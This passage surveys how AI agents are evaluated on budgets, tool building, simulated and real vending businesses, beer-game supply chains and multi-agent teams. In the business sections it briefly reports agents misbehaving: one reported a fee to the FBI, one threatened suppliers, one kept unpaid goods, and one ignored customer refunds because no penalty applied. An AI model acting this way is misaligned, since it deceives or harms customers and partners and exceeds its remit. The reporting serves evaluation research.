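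The ideal policy follows from a formula for the value of a run. If a correct answer is worth R and each unit of cost counts as λ, a correct run of cost C is worth R − λC and a wrong one −λC. Going over budget is never acceptable. It follows that an affordable action is worth buying if

R × (increase in the chance of a correct answer) > λ × price

With R = 1,000 and λ = 1, the research tool is worth its 260 units if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 26 percentage points. No tool can raise it that much if local documents already give the agent a 90% chance, but the tool may well be worth using if the agent has only a 10% chance.

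A policy that never makes this comparison can still have a high overall success rate. A simple program that always used the expensive option succeeded on 76.3% of the tasks. It had access to the correct answers, so the tasks tested only its spending decisions. Wu and colleagues therefore split the tasks into a group that mostly tests willingness to spend and one that tests restraint. They report the lower of the two scores, which was 12.2% for this program.

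Three models worked directly with the priced tools. To succeed, they had to answer correctly within the budget after consulting evidence.

| | All tasks | Spending group | Restraint group | Average cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% | 207 | about 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% | 268 | about 1,540 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% | 97 | about 2,460 |

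GPT-5.4 cost the least per task but the most per success. It saved money mainly by answering from memory or giving up. On the 115 questions that required the research tool, it gave up 45 times and never used the tool. By contrast, on questions that a cheap search could answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro went over budget 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 74% of the time.

The two groups don't separate the decisions perfectly. The cheaper model was good enough for 53 of the 222 tasks in the spending group. The program that always paid for the expensive option still scored 100% on that group, because the budget covered either model. A budget limit reveals overspending only if the wasteful choice would exceed it.

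### Does a larger budget change the choice?

An agent can stay within its budget without taking any notice of it. To find out whether the budget affects an agent's decisions, the evaluator has to change the budget and leave the task alone. Wu and colleagues did this with three budgets for each kind of question:

| | Tight | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget where research was needed | 202 | 370 | 644 |
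| GPT-5.4 used the research tool | 0 of 115 | 1 of 115 | 3 of 115 |
| Budget where a cheap search was enough | 90 | 240 | 480 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro used the research tool | 1 of 72 | 1 of 72 | 14 of 72 |

Solving a question with the research tool takes about 322 units, so only the medium and loose budgets allow it. An agent that paid attention to its budget would avoid the tool with a budget of 202 units and use it with 370. GPT-5.4 rarely used the tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a larger budget by doing research it did not need.

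GPT-5.4's result may reflect more than how it budgets. It made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of these runs, which suggests that it was reluctant to use tools whatever the budget. Each model also had only one run per question and budget, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. The method will remain useful after these results are out of date, because the evaluator knows in advance at what budget the right choice changes.

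A team at Atlassian built the benchmark and set its prices in invented units. To check whether these numbers mattered, the team multiplied or divided each price by a random factor of up to two. The ideal run and the mistaken one kept the same order of cost in all 50,000 trials. A company with very different price ratios would still need to recalculate the right answers.

### When to build a tool

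Spending is harder to judge when it pays off later. Suppose that a reusable tool costs 30 units to build. A job costs 5 units without the tool and 1 unit with it. For n jobs, building is cheaper if

30 + n < 5n

which means that n must be greater than 7.5. Seven jobs cost 37 units with the tool and 35 without it. Eight cost 38 with it and 40 without it, so the tool pays for itself from the eighth use.

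An agent rarely knows in advance how often it will use a tool. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests what agents do without this knowledge. An agent receives 60 problems one at a time, drawn from eight types. It can build at most three tools, and each tool earns a point for the current problem and for every later one of the same type. Three of the types make up about 85% of the problems, but the agent is not told which three. A good policy is therefore to skip a type the first time it appears and build a tool when it comes up again.

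The researchers presented the same sequences in four ways. The simplest version used coloured balls as the problems, and the agent could choose a colour to collect. The second used real mathematics problems but required no code. In the third, the agent had to write code to claim a type, but nobody checked whether the code worked. In the fourth, it had to build and use working tools. The table shows how often the agent committed one of its three choices the first time it saw a type.

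| | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Code required | Working tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models mostly waited when choosing colours and almost never waited when building tools. An evaluator who tested budgeting only with an abstract game would therefore overestimate how well they budget when building tools. Wang and Xu suspect the cause is training on unrelated coding tasks, where a tool built for one problem has no later use, but they did not test this. The two GPT models also ran with reasoning switched off.

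Building as soon as a problem type appears is a serious mistake in this benchmark but not necessarily elsewhere. On the benchmark's own sequences, an agent that does this earns 34.6 points on average, while one that waits for the type's second appearance earns 43.0. The gap is this large because the designers made sure that a rare type appeared among the first three problems. If every mix of common and rare types were equally likely, building immediately would earn 36.7 points on average and waiting would earn 37.0.

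A stronger test charges points for each tool, as in the break-even example. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers charged up to 24 points per tool. Common types came up about 13 to 23 times, so at 24 points almost no tool could break even. When the model had to write code and could build three tools, it still built one 99% of the time when it met a new type and had a choice left. With coloured balls, that fell to 6%.

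The model's final score was nearly as bad with coloured balls (−33 points) as with code (−39), although its timing with the balls looks like good judgement. The best possible score was about zero. The high price made the model wait longer, but it still bought something in every session, when it should have bought nothing. An evaluation that measures only when an agent spends would miss this mistake.

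Other failures to build useful tools have little to do with the budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn a model's ability into a cheap, reusable program. In 48 of 60 runs, the program did clearly worse than the model did answering directly. The researchers then let the runs that had hit their limit continue, and 47 of the 60 still fell short. Some agents improved substantially with the extra budget, but most failures had another cause. An evaluator can easily check whether the budget caused a failure by rerunning the agent with a looser limit.

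### Telling the agent what it has left

If agents budget badly because they lose track of what they have spent, telling them should help. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) adds a "Budget Tracker" to web-research agents. The tracker starts by giving the agent brief advice on how to act when a lot or a little of the budget remains. After each tool result, it lists how many calls the agent has used and has left.

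Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. Searches and page visits each had a separate limit.

| | Limit per tool | Correct | Average cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it had with no tracker and a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less. But when the limit was 10 in both cases, adding the tracker raised spending as well as accuracy, and each correct answer cost slightly more. So the tracker led the agent to use more of its allowance, without necessarily making each call more productive.

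Without the tracker, larger budgets soon stopped helping. With 100 searches available, the agent made only about 14 on average, stopping because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. When the tracker showed its remaining budget, the agent kept improving as the budget grew.

The gain was much bigger for a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 55.4% of the bugs with the tracker and 36.8% without it, with almost the same number of calls and cost. At a limit of 70 calls, the difference was smaller, with 70.0% fixed with the tracker and 63.0% without it. One likely reason is that a coding agent gets no credit for a fix it hasn't submitted. If it knows how many calls it has left, it can submit in time, which matters most when the limit is tight.

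The tracker results don't necessarily contradict the finding that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made poor use of larger budgets, because the tests require different skills. A count of remaining calls helps an agent decide how long to keep going, but the priced tasks depended on judging whether the evidence it already had was good enough, which a count doesn't show. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tried a more active kind of control at four budget levels and also found that it helped unevenly and that more budget was not always better.

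It is also unclear which part of the tracker helps. Along with the numbers, the agent receives advice and a reminder to use its resources well, and either might improve its work without the numbers. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) sets out an experiment that can separate these effects for coding agents. Every agent has the same enforced limit. Some are told about it, while others get a neutral sentence of the same length as a placebo. If both groups improved equally over agents that got neither, knowing the budget would not be the cause.

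Evaluators should give every agent in a comparison the same information about its budget. Otherwise, a line of text in the scaffold could produce an 18-point lead.

### Which measures to report together

No single number covers forecasting, choosing and stopping, so an evaluator should report several from the same runs:

- **Success and cost**: the share of tasks solved within the limit, the average cost of all runs including failures, and the cost per success.
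- **How runs ended**: how many hit the limit, how many the agent gave up on, and how many of those it could have solved.
- **Spending and restraint**: separate success rates for tasks that justify an expensive action and tasks that don't.
- **Response to the budget**: what the agent chose at budgets just below and well above the price of the action it needed.
- **Forecasts**: the hit rate, and how many of the misses were too low.
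- **Early stopping**: the cost saved on failed runs and the successes lost.

If several agents share one budget, its division among them is a matter of coordination and needs its own measures.

Low spending alone doesn't make an agent good, because an agent that gives up immediately spends the least. Cost per success corrects for this but can still mislead. Suppose one agent spends $1 per task and succeeds 20% of the time, while another spends $3 and succeeds 60% of the time. Both cost $5 per success. If a success is worth $20, the first agent gains 0.2 × $20 − $1 = $3 per task and the second gains 0.6 × $20 − $3 = $9, so the second is the better choice. If a success is worth only $4, both agents lose money and neither is worth running.

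## What do simulated businesses show about managing stock and money?

An agent that runs a simulated shop has to keep trading with the money and stock its earlier purchases have left it. If it spends $400 of its $500 on sweets that sell slowly, it has only $100 for everything else until they sell. Goods arrive days after the agent orders them, so it has to reorder before it runs out. The simulated clock pauses while the agent decides, so speed gives no advantage. The Warehouse simulation has most of these features but tested only forecasts, whereas Vending-Bench scores how well the agent manages the business.

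### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of one simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine, which has 12 slots. The agent finds products and wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email, and a language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A subagent acts as a worker who can fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each action moves the simulated clock forward 5 minutes to 5 hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold.

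A formula determines each product's sales. It starts from a normal level, lowers it if the price is high, and adjusts for the day of the week, season, weather and variety on offer. It then adds random noise, but sales can't exceed the stock in the machine. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is the sum of its cash, any money still in the machine, and unsold stock valued at its purchase price.

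Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and one person played once for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold | Fewest items sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

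Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, even though its result of $476 was a loss of only $24, or 12 days' fees. The comparison with the person is rough because there was only one human run, which can't show how much a person's results vary. That run also covered 67 days, while Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 120 and so had longer to earn.

### How runs collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent tried to stock goods before they had arrived. The wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its subagent to fill the machine that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. When the subagent reported that the goods weren't there, the agent could have solved the problem by checking again a few hours later.

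In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped working for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old email, filled the machine and made some sales.

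Each model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up, so Backlund and Petersson checked whether a full memory caused the collapses. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Nine models are too few to be conclusive, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

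### Scores in 2026

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent still starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but a run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent fails to pay it for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, deliveries can be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. It is scored only on the money in its account at the end, so it should run down its stock in the last weeks.

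These are five of the ten highest scores on the leaderboard in late September 2026, each an average of five runs:

| | Final balance | ± |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three newer models, with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5 had made.

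Whether chance could explain these gaps depends partly on what the ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation of the five runs, GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Claude Opus 5 is about four times its standard error (the amount by which chance typically shifts such a difference). If the ± is already a standard error, the lead is less than twice that amount, and chance is harder to rule out. The $245 gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance in either case.

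According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining or by finding better suppliers. Collapses therefore seem to matter much less among the best models than they did in 2025, while bargaining matters a good deal. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, though no person has achieved this in the test.

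### A real shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job in the real world. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock and set the prices, and people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

The agent monitored its stock and reordered when products ran low, but the shop still lost money, mostly because of how the agent set prices and dealt with customers. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It turned down an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. Employees also talked it into giving discounts. It agreed to abolish them but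 brought them back within days.

The first Vending-Bench could not have shown that agents give discounts too readily, because it simulated customers with a formula that did not let them haggle. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real vending machines when it added refund demands and dishonest suppliers to the second version.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before ordering and browse suppliers' websites. Its instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, but the models, tools and instructions all changed at the same time, so we can't tell from the profits how much each contributed.

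Adding a second agent as chief executive had a more doubtful effect. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled, and the shop earned nothing on either. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have wrongly judged the chief executive to be disciplined.

The agents remained easy to mislead. They were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Wall Street Journal reporters became the customers, an agent that started with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to the magazine Futurism, the purchases ruined it financially.

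### Stock control on its own

In the beer distribution game, which business schools have used since the 1960s, a factory supplies a distributor, who supplies a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. Each week, the four players decide only how much to order from the stage above. The game leaves out prices, bargaining and customers' tricks. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't fill yet. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

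In the standard version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Human players regularly turn this small change into huge swings in orders, known as the bullwhip effect. A player whose stock is running out orders extra, often more than once before the first shipment arrives. The player who supplies them then mistakes those orders for a surge in demand. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), one of several recent studies of language models in the game, traces the effect to this lack of shared information and to overreaction.

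The usual measure of the swing is

variance of a player's orders / variance of customer demand

A value above 1 means that the player's orders vary more than customers' purchases do. For example, suppose that a retailer and a wholesaler each order enough to bring their stock, including goods on the way, to twice the latest week's demand. If customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and then 8, the orders are:

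| Week | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | |
| Retailer | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 152 | 38 |

In week 5, the retailer orders 16 units, 8 to replace what it sold and 8 because its target has risen from 8 to 16. The wholesaler sees orders jump from 4 to 16 and applies the same rule, so it orders 40 and then nothing for two weeks. The rule looks sensible, but it makes the wholesaler's orders vary 38 times as much as demand.

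A low ratio isn't always good. A retailer that ordered 4 units every week would have a ratio of 0 but a growing backlog of unfilled orders, so the ratio should be reported with the costs.

### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to copies of the same model and played a 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand. The last row shows a version of Qwen-3 4B that they trained on simulated supply chains with varying demand.

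| | Average cost | Costliest run | Standard deviation / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues compared the models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game. Without special preparation, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 77% lower than the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower, while older models' costs were about twice the students'. These percentages are approximate, since the first implies an average student cost of about 6,900 and the second about 5,900. Long and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers did about as well as students. But the comparison may favor the models, because the game is commonly used in teaching and a model may have read that demand settles at 8, which a first-time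 player doesn't know. A test with an unfamiliar demand pattern would remove that advantage.

The spread between runs is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use such agents. GPT-5 mini's most expensive run cost more than twice its average on the same task. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in a given week hardly differed between runs, but the differences grew at each stage towards the factory and as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". It also appeared when customers bought exactly 4 units every week. The usual ratio divides by the variance of demand, which is zero in that case, so they compared orders for the same week across runs instead.

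Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 samples for each order did not make the system reliable. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable rule for ordering and tend to overreact to unfilled orders or overlook goods already on the way.

A simple spending limit helped more. When no player could order more than its budget allowed, costs fell by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 25% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which was less prone to panic buying to begin with. Telling every player what customers were buying that week also lowered costs for all the models in that test. Information about stock and shipments, however, helped little and often made the swings worse. By contrast, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment with people by Croson and Donohue in which shared stock information reduced the swings but didn't end them.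 An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a report that helps human managers will help an agent.

### What to report beside profit

Final profit depends on several skills and a good deal of luck. In the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human participant, 473 on average against 344, but priced them too low. After fees, it gained about 17 cents per item, while the person gained about a dollar. A ranking by profit puts the person ahead but doesn't show that pricing made the difference.

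An agent can also raise its balance by being dishonest. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes six runs of a version of the test in which agents compete at the same location. Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across the six runs. In one run, it reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring refund requests. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds.

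The records of a run contain enough to separate these things. Take two invented agents that each finish a year of Vending-Bench 2 with $6,000:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Average margin per item | $0.90 | $1.80 |
| Cost of stock left unsold | $70 | $970 |
| Days with the best seller out of stock | 6 | 74 |
| Lowest cash balance | $310 | $9 |
| Days to recover from a late delivery | 2 | 19 |

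Both balances can be calculated from the first three rows. Agent A earned 7,000 × $0.90 = $6,300 and agent B earned 4,000 × $1.80 = $7,200. Subtracting the cost of the unsold stock and $730 in daily fees, then adding the $500 each agent started with, leaves both with $6,000. Agent A controls its stock well but should bargain harder. Agent B gets excellent margins but buys the wrong things, and at its lowest point it could pay the daily fee for only four more days.

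Evaluators should separate days when a product was missing only from the vending machine from days when it was also missing from storage. In the first case, the agent had bought enough but failed to restock the machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable run, Backlund and Petersson saw the agent order new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. This barely lowered the score, because the first version of the benchmark counted unsold stock at its full purchase price.

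The lowest cash balance shows how close the agent came to failure, even if its final figure is good. A low balance isn't always a sign of poor planning, since an agent may sensibly put nearly all its cash into goods that sell within days. The evaluator can measure recovery as the number of days from a late delivery until sales return to their average for the week before. To compare agents fairly, the evaluator has to delay the same delivery by the same amount for each one. Using the same weather and random noise for all of them also removes some of the luck from the other measures, and repeated runs show how much is left.

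### From the simulation to a real business

Andon Labs' real businesses give some idea of how far the simulated results carry over. By August 2025 the company had seven vending machines in offices, with total sales of over $14,000 (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article on the company's software for running businesses with agents, reports that the best models could operate the machine at Anthropic profitably by the end of 2025. Results from real machines therefore improved as scores in the simulation rose. However, people still helped with ordering and restocking, and the simulation leaves out their mistakes and delays.

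Larger businesses have been harder for agents to run. According to the same article, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm lost money at first because of rent and wages. The shop's agent had a budget of $100,000, and News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year. The simulated machine's fees were $730 a year, so a slow start costs the shop far more. The agent also had to manage staff. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took months to act on an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. As of September 2026, the shop was still not profitable.

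The vending machine simulation also doesn't test whether an agent can find customers, because the machine has them from the first day it is full. A real business needs customers before good stock management can help it. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents start real online businesses from their own ideas. Of eight businesses that it lists, none had made more than four sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The test is new, though, and some of the businesses may have had little time to make sales.

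In the beer game, the trained agents did well partly because one shared model learned from the experience of all four stages. But real suppliers are mostly separate firms that don't share their costs. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, orders became only slightly steadier, and extreme orders remained. This result is the better guide for a company that controls only its own warehouse.

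## How should coordination among several agents be judged?

In the beer game, each player has a fixed role and can't talk to the others, but someone who builds a team of AI agents can choose how many agents to use, what each one does and which of them can exchange messages. Several agents can work in parallel and gather more information than one, but they use tokens to explain their work to each other and lose details when they do. A team therefore has to outperform a single agent with the same resources to show that its coordination helps.

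### Five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five common arrangements:

- **One agent** works through the whole task in a single loop and can see what it has done so far.
- **Independent agents** work without seeing one another's results, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **An orchestrator with subagents** divides the task, assigns the parts, and checks and combines the results. The subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, much as units in a military hierarchy report upwards.
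- **Equals** send each other messages through several rounds of debate to reach a shared answer.
- **A mixture** has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents exchange some messages directly.

The standard teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the arrangement required one.

### Large gains and large losses

The 2026 revision of the study covers 260 configurations, each of which is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. It tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks (9 × 5 × 4 = 180) and eight models in the same arrangements on two more (8 × 5 × 2 = 80). Most of the models were from 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools stayed the same across arrangements. The table shows average success rates on five of the six benchmarks. Some of these averages were calculated from the published percentage changes or the scores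 of individual models.

| | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Equals | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 62% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32% | 29% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |

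The best-known result is a relative gain of 81% on financial research, from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. In one example, three subagents separately studied regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to study these one after another and covered less.

But independent agents, which exchanged no messages, reached about 55%, so roughly 70% of the gain needed no coordination. Part of that share may come from the scoring, which checks answers against experts' lists of required points. Three answers joined together are likely to cover more of those points than one.

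The largest loss, 70%, came on PlanCraft, where an agent has to make an item in the game Minecraft from the materials it holds. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in place and crafts the item. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Each step depends on the one before, so the longest chain of dependent tasks is nearly the whole job, and extra agents can't shorten it. The 70% loss was for independent agents, whose answers nobody reconciled. The loss was 50% with an orchestrator and 39% with the mixture.

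Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into parallel parts. The two examples fit this conclusion well, but the study has no independent measure of how divisible a task is. Its complexity scores for financial research (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) are almost the same. Each score is also partly based on how much teams lost on that benchmark, so it can't be used to predict the loss.

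### What the measures count

The study defines coordination overhead as the extra turns a team takes:

overhead = (team's turns − one agent's turns) / one agent's turns

A team with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent averaged 7.2, so the team's overhead was (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the ratio of the team's turns to the single agent's. This team's efficiency was 0.463 / (27.7 / 7.2) = 0.120. The success rates below appear to cover only four of the six benchmarks.

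| | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Equals | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0 | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.074 |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Efficiency counts every turn equally, so it penalizes teams whose agents work at the same time, and it doesn't measure how long the user waits.

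Error amplification is the easiest of these measures to misread. It is an estimate, based on the tokens in the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent agents have a value of 17.2, but they failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents (63.0% of the time versus 53.4%). The same study records no coordination failures for independent agents, because they never communicate, so it is hard to say what the value means for them.

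Error amplification also does little to explain results. In a statistical model of all 260 configurations, it had no significant effect on success, either alone (p = 0.66) or combined with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. Error amplification combined with the single agent's success rate did reach p = 0.022. But the model tests 19 effects, so about one would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, and this one is not significant after correcting for that. The study did not connect the 17.2 figure to success, so it is a weak reason to add an orchestrator.

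### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues report matching total reasoning tokens across all systems, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. This is a small budget for an agent. If each arrangement used 4,800 tokens, a single agent had about 667 for each of its 7.2 turns, while a team with an orchestrator had about 173 for each of its 27.7. Teams might do better with a larger budget.

Other figures in the study are inconsistent with an equal budget. Single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as teams with an orchestrator, but their success rates were almost the same, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The limits on iterations, meaning cycles of reasoning and acting, were also unequal. A single agent had up to 10, while an orchestrator could run five rounds with three subagents and three iterations each, for a total of 45 before counting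 its own.

The text leaves unclear whether all tokens were matched or only some. If teams had more tokens than single agents, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence against coordination, because a shortage of tokens can't explain them, but their gains on financial research are weaker evidence for it, because more tokens might have helped a single agent too.

### The 45% rule

The statistical model explained 37.3% of the variance in success on configurations it had not seen. A version with only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%. The measures of coordination, the single agent's success rate and the interactions between these factors together added 1.3 percentage points.

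Kim and colleagues put more weight on whether their predictive model could choose the best arrangement, which it did for 87% of held-out configurations. That accuracy did not carry over well to newer language models. When GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models did web research, the predictive model chose the mixed arrangement every time, and that arrangement never performed best.

The study also produced a simple rule that a team helps when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of the tasks and hurts above that. This is plausible because an agent that already does well leaves little for a team to improve. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of four teams would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But picking the best of four favours the teams. If we average the four teams' published scores instead, the rule holds in 13 of 16 combinations. In the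 other three, it predicted a gain but the teams did worse on average than the single agent.

Chance is a more serious problem, because each of those scores comes from only 20 tasks. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%. If the single agent happens to score 30%, the team will probably score higher and appear to help. If the single agent happens to score 60%, the same team will probably appear to hurt. So luck alone produces the pattern the rule describes. The effect behind the rule is also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation among results from the same benchmark.

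In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service. They registered their plan in advance and measured each model's ability on separate tasks, which avoids the problem with luck. In their team, an orchestrator talked to a simulated customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser answered questions about the company's rules. Six models handled customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company in about 7,950 conversations. The team's token limit in each conversation depended on how many tokens the single agent had used.

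The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average. In the two combinations where the rule predicted that a team would help, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the ceiling, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

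This is strong evidence against that team but weaker evidence against teams in general. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full test on it. In the combination that ended in a tie, switching to a different simulated customer gave the team a 10-point lead. The 45% rule is useful for deciding where to try a team first, but a direct comparison is still needed.

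### How teams fail

An evaluator can sort a team's errors by type to find out why it failed. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, has 14 types of failure in three groups: specification faults, misalignment between agents, and verification failures. The taxonomy is fairly reliable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for agreement between annotators.

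Only misalignment requires more than one agent. A vague instruction or a missing final check can ruin the work of a single agent just as easily, so blaming every failed team run on coordination would exaggerate the problem. Kim and colleagues drew on this taxonomy and counted four kinds of error:

| | Baseline | Independent | Orchestrator | Equals | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | not given |
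| Accumulates errors in numbers | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Leaves out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | not given |
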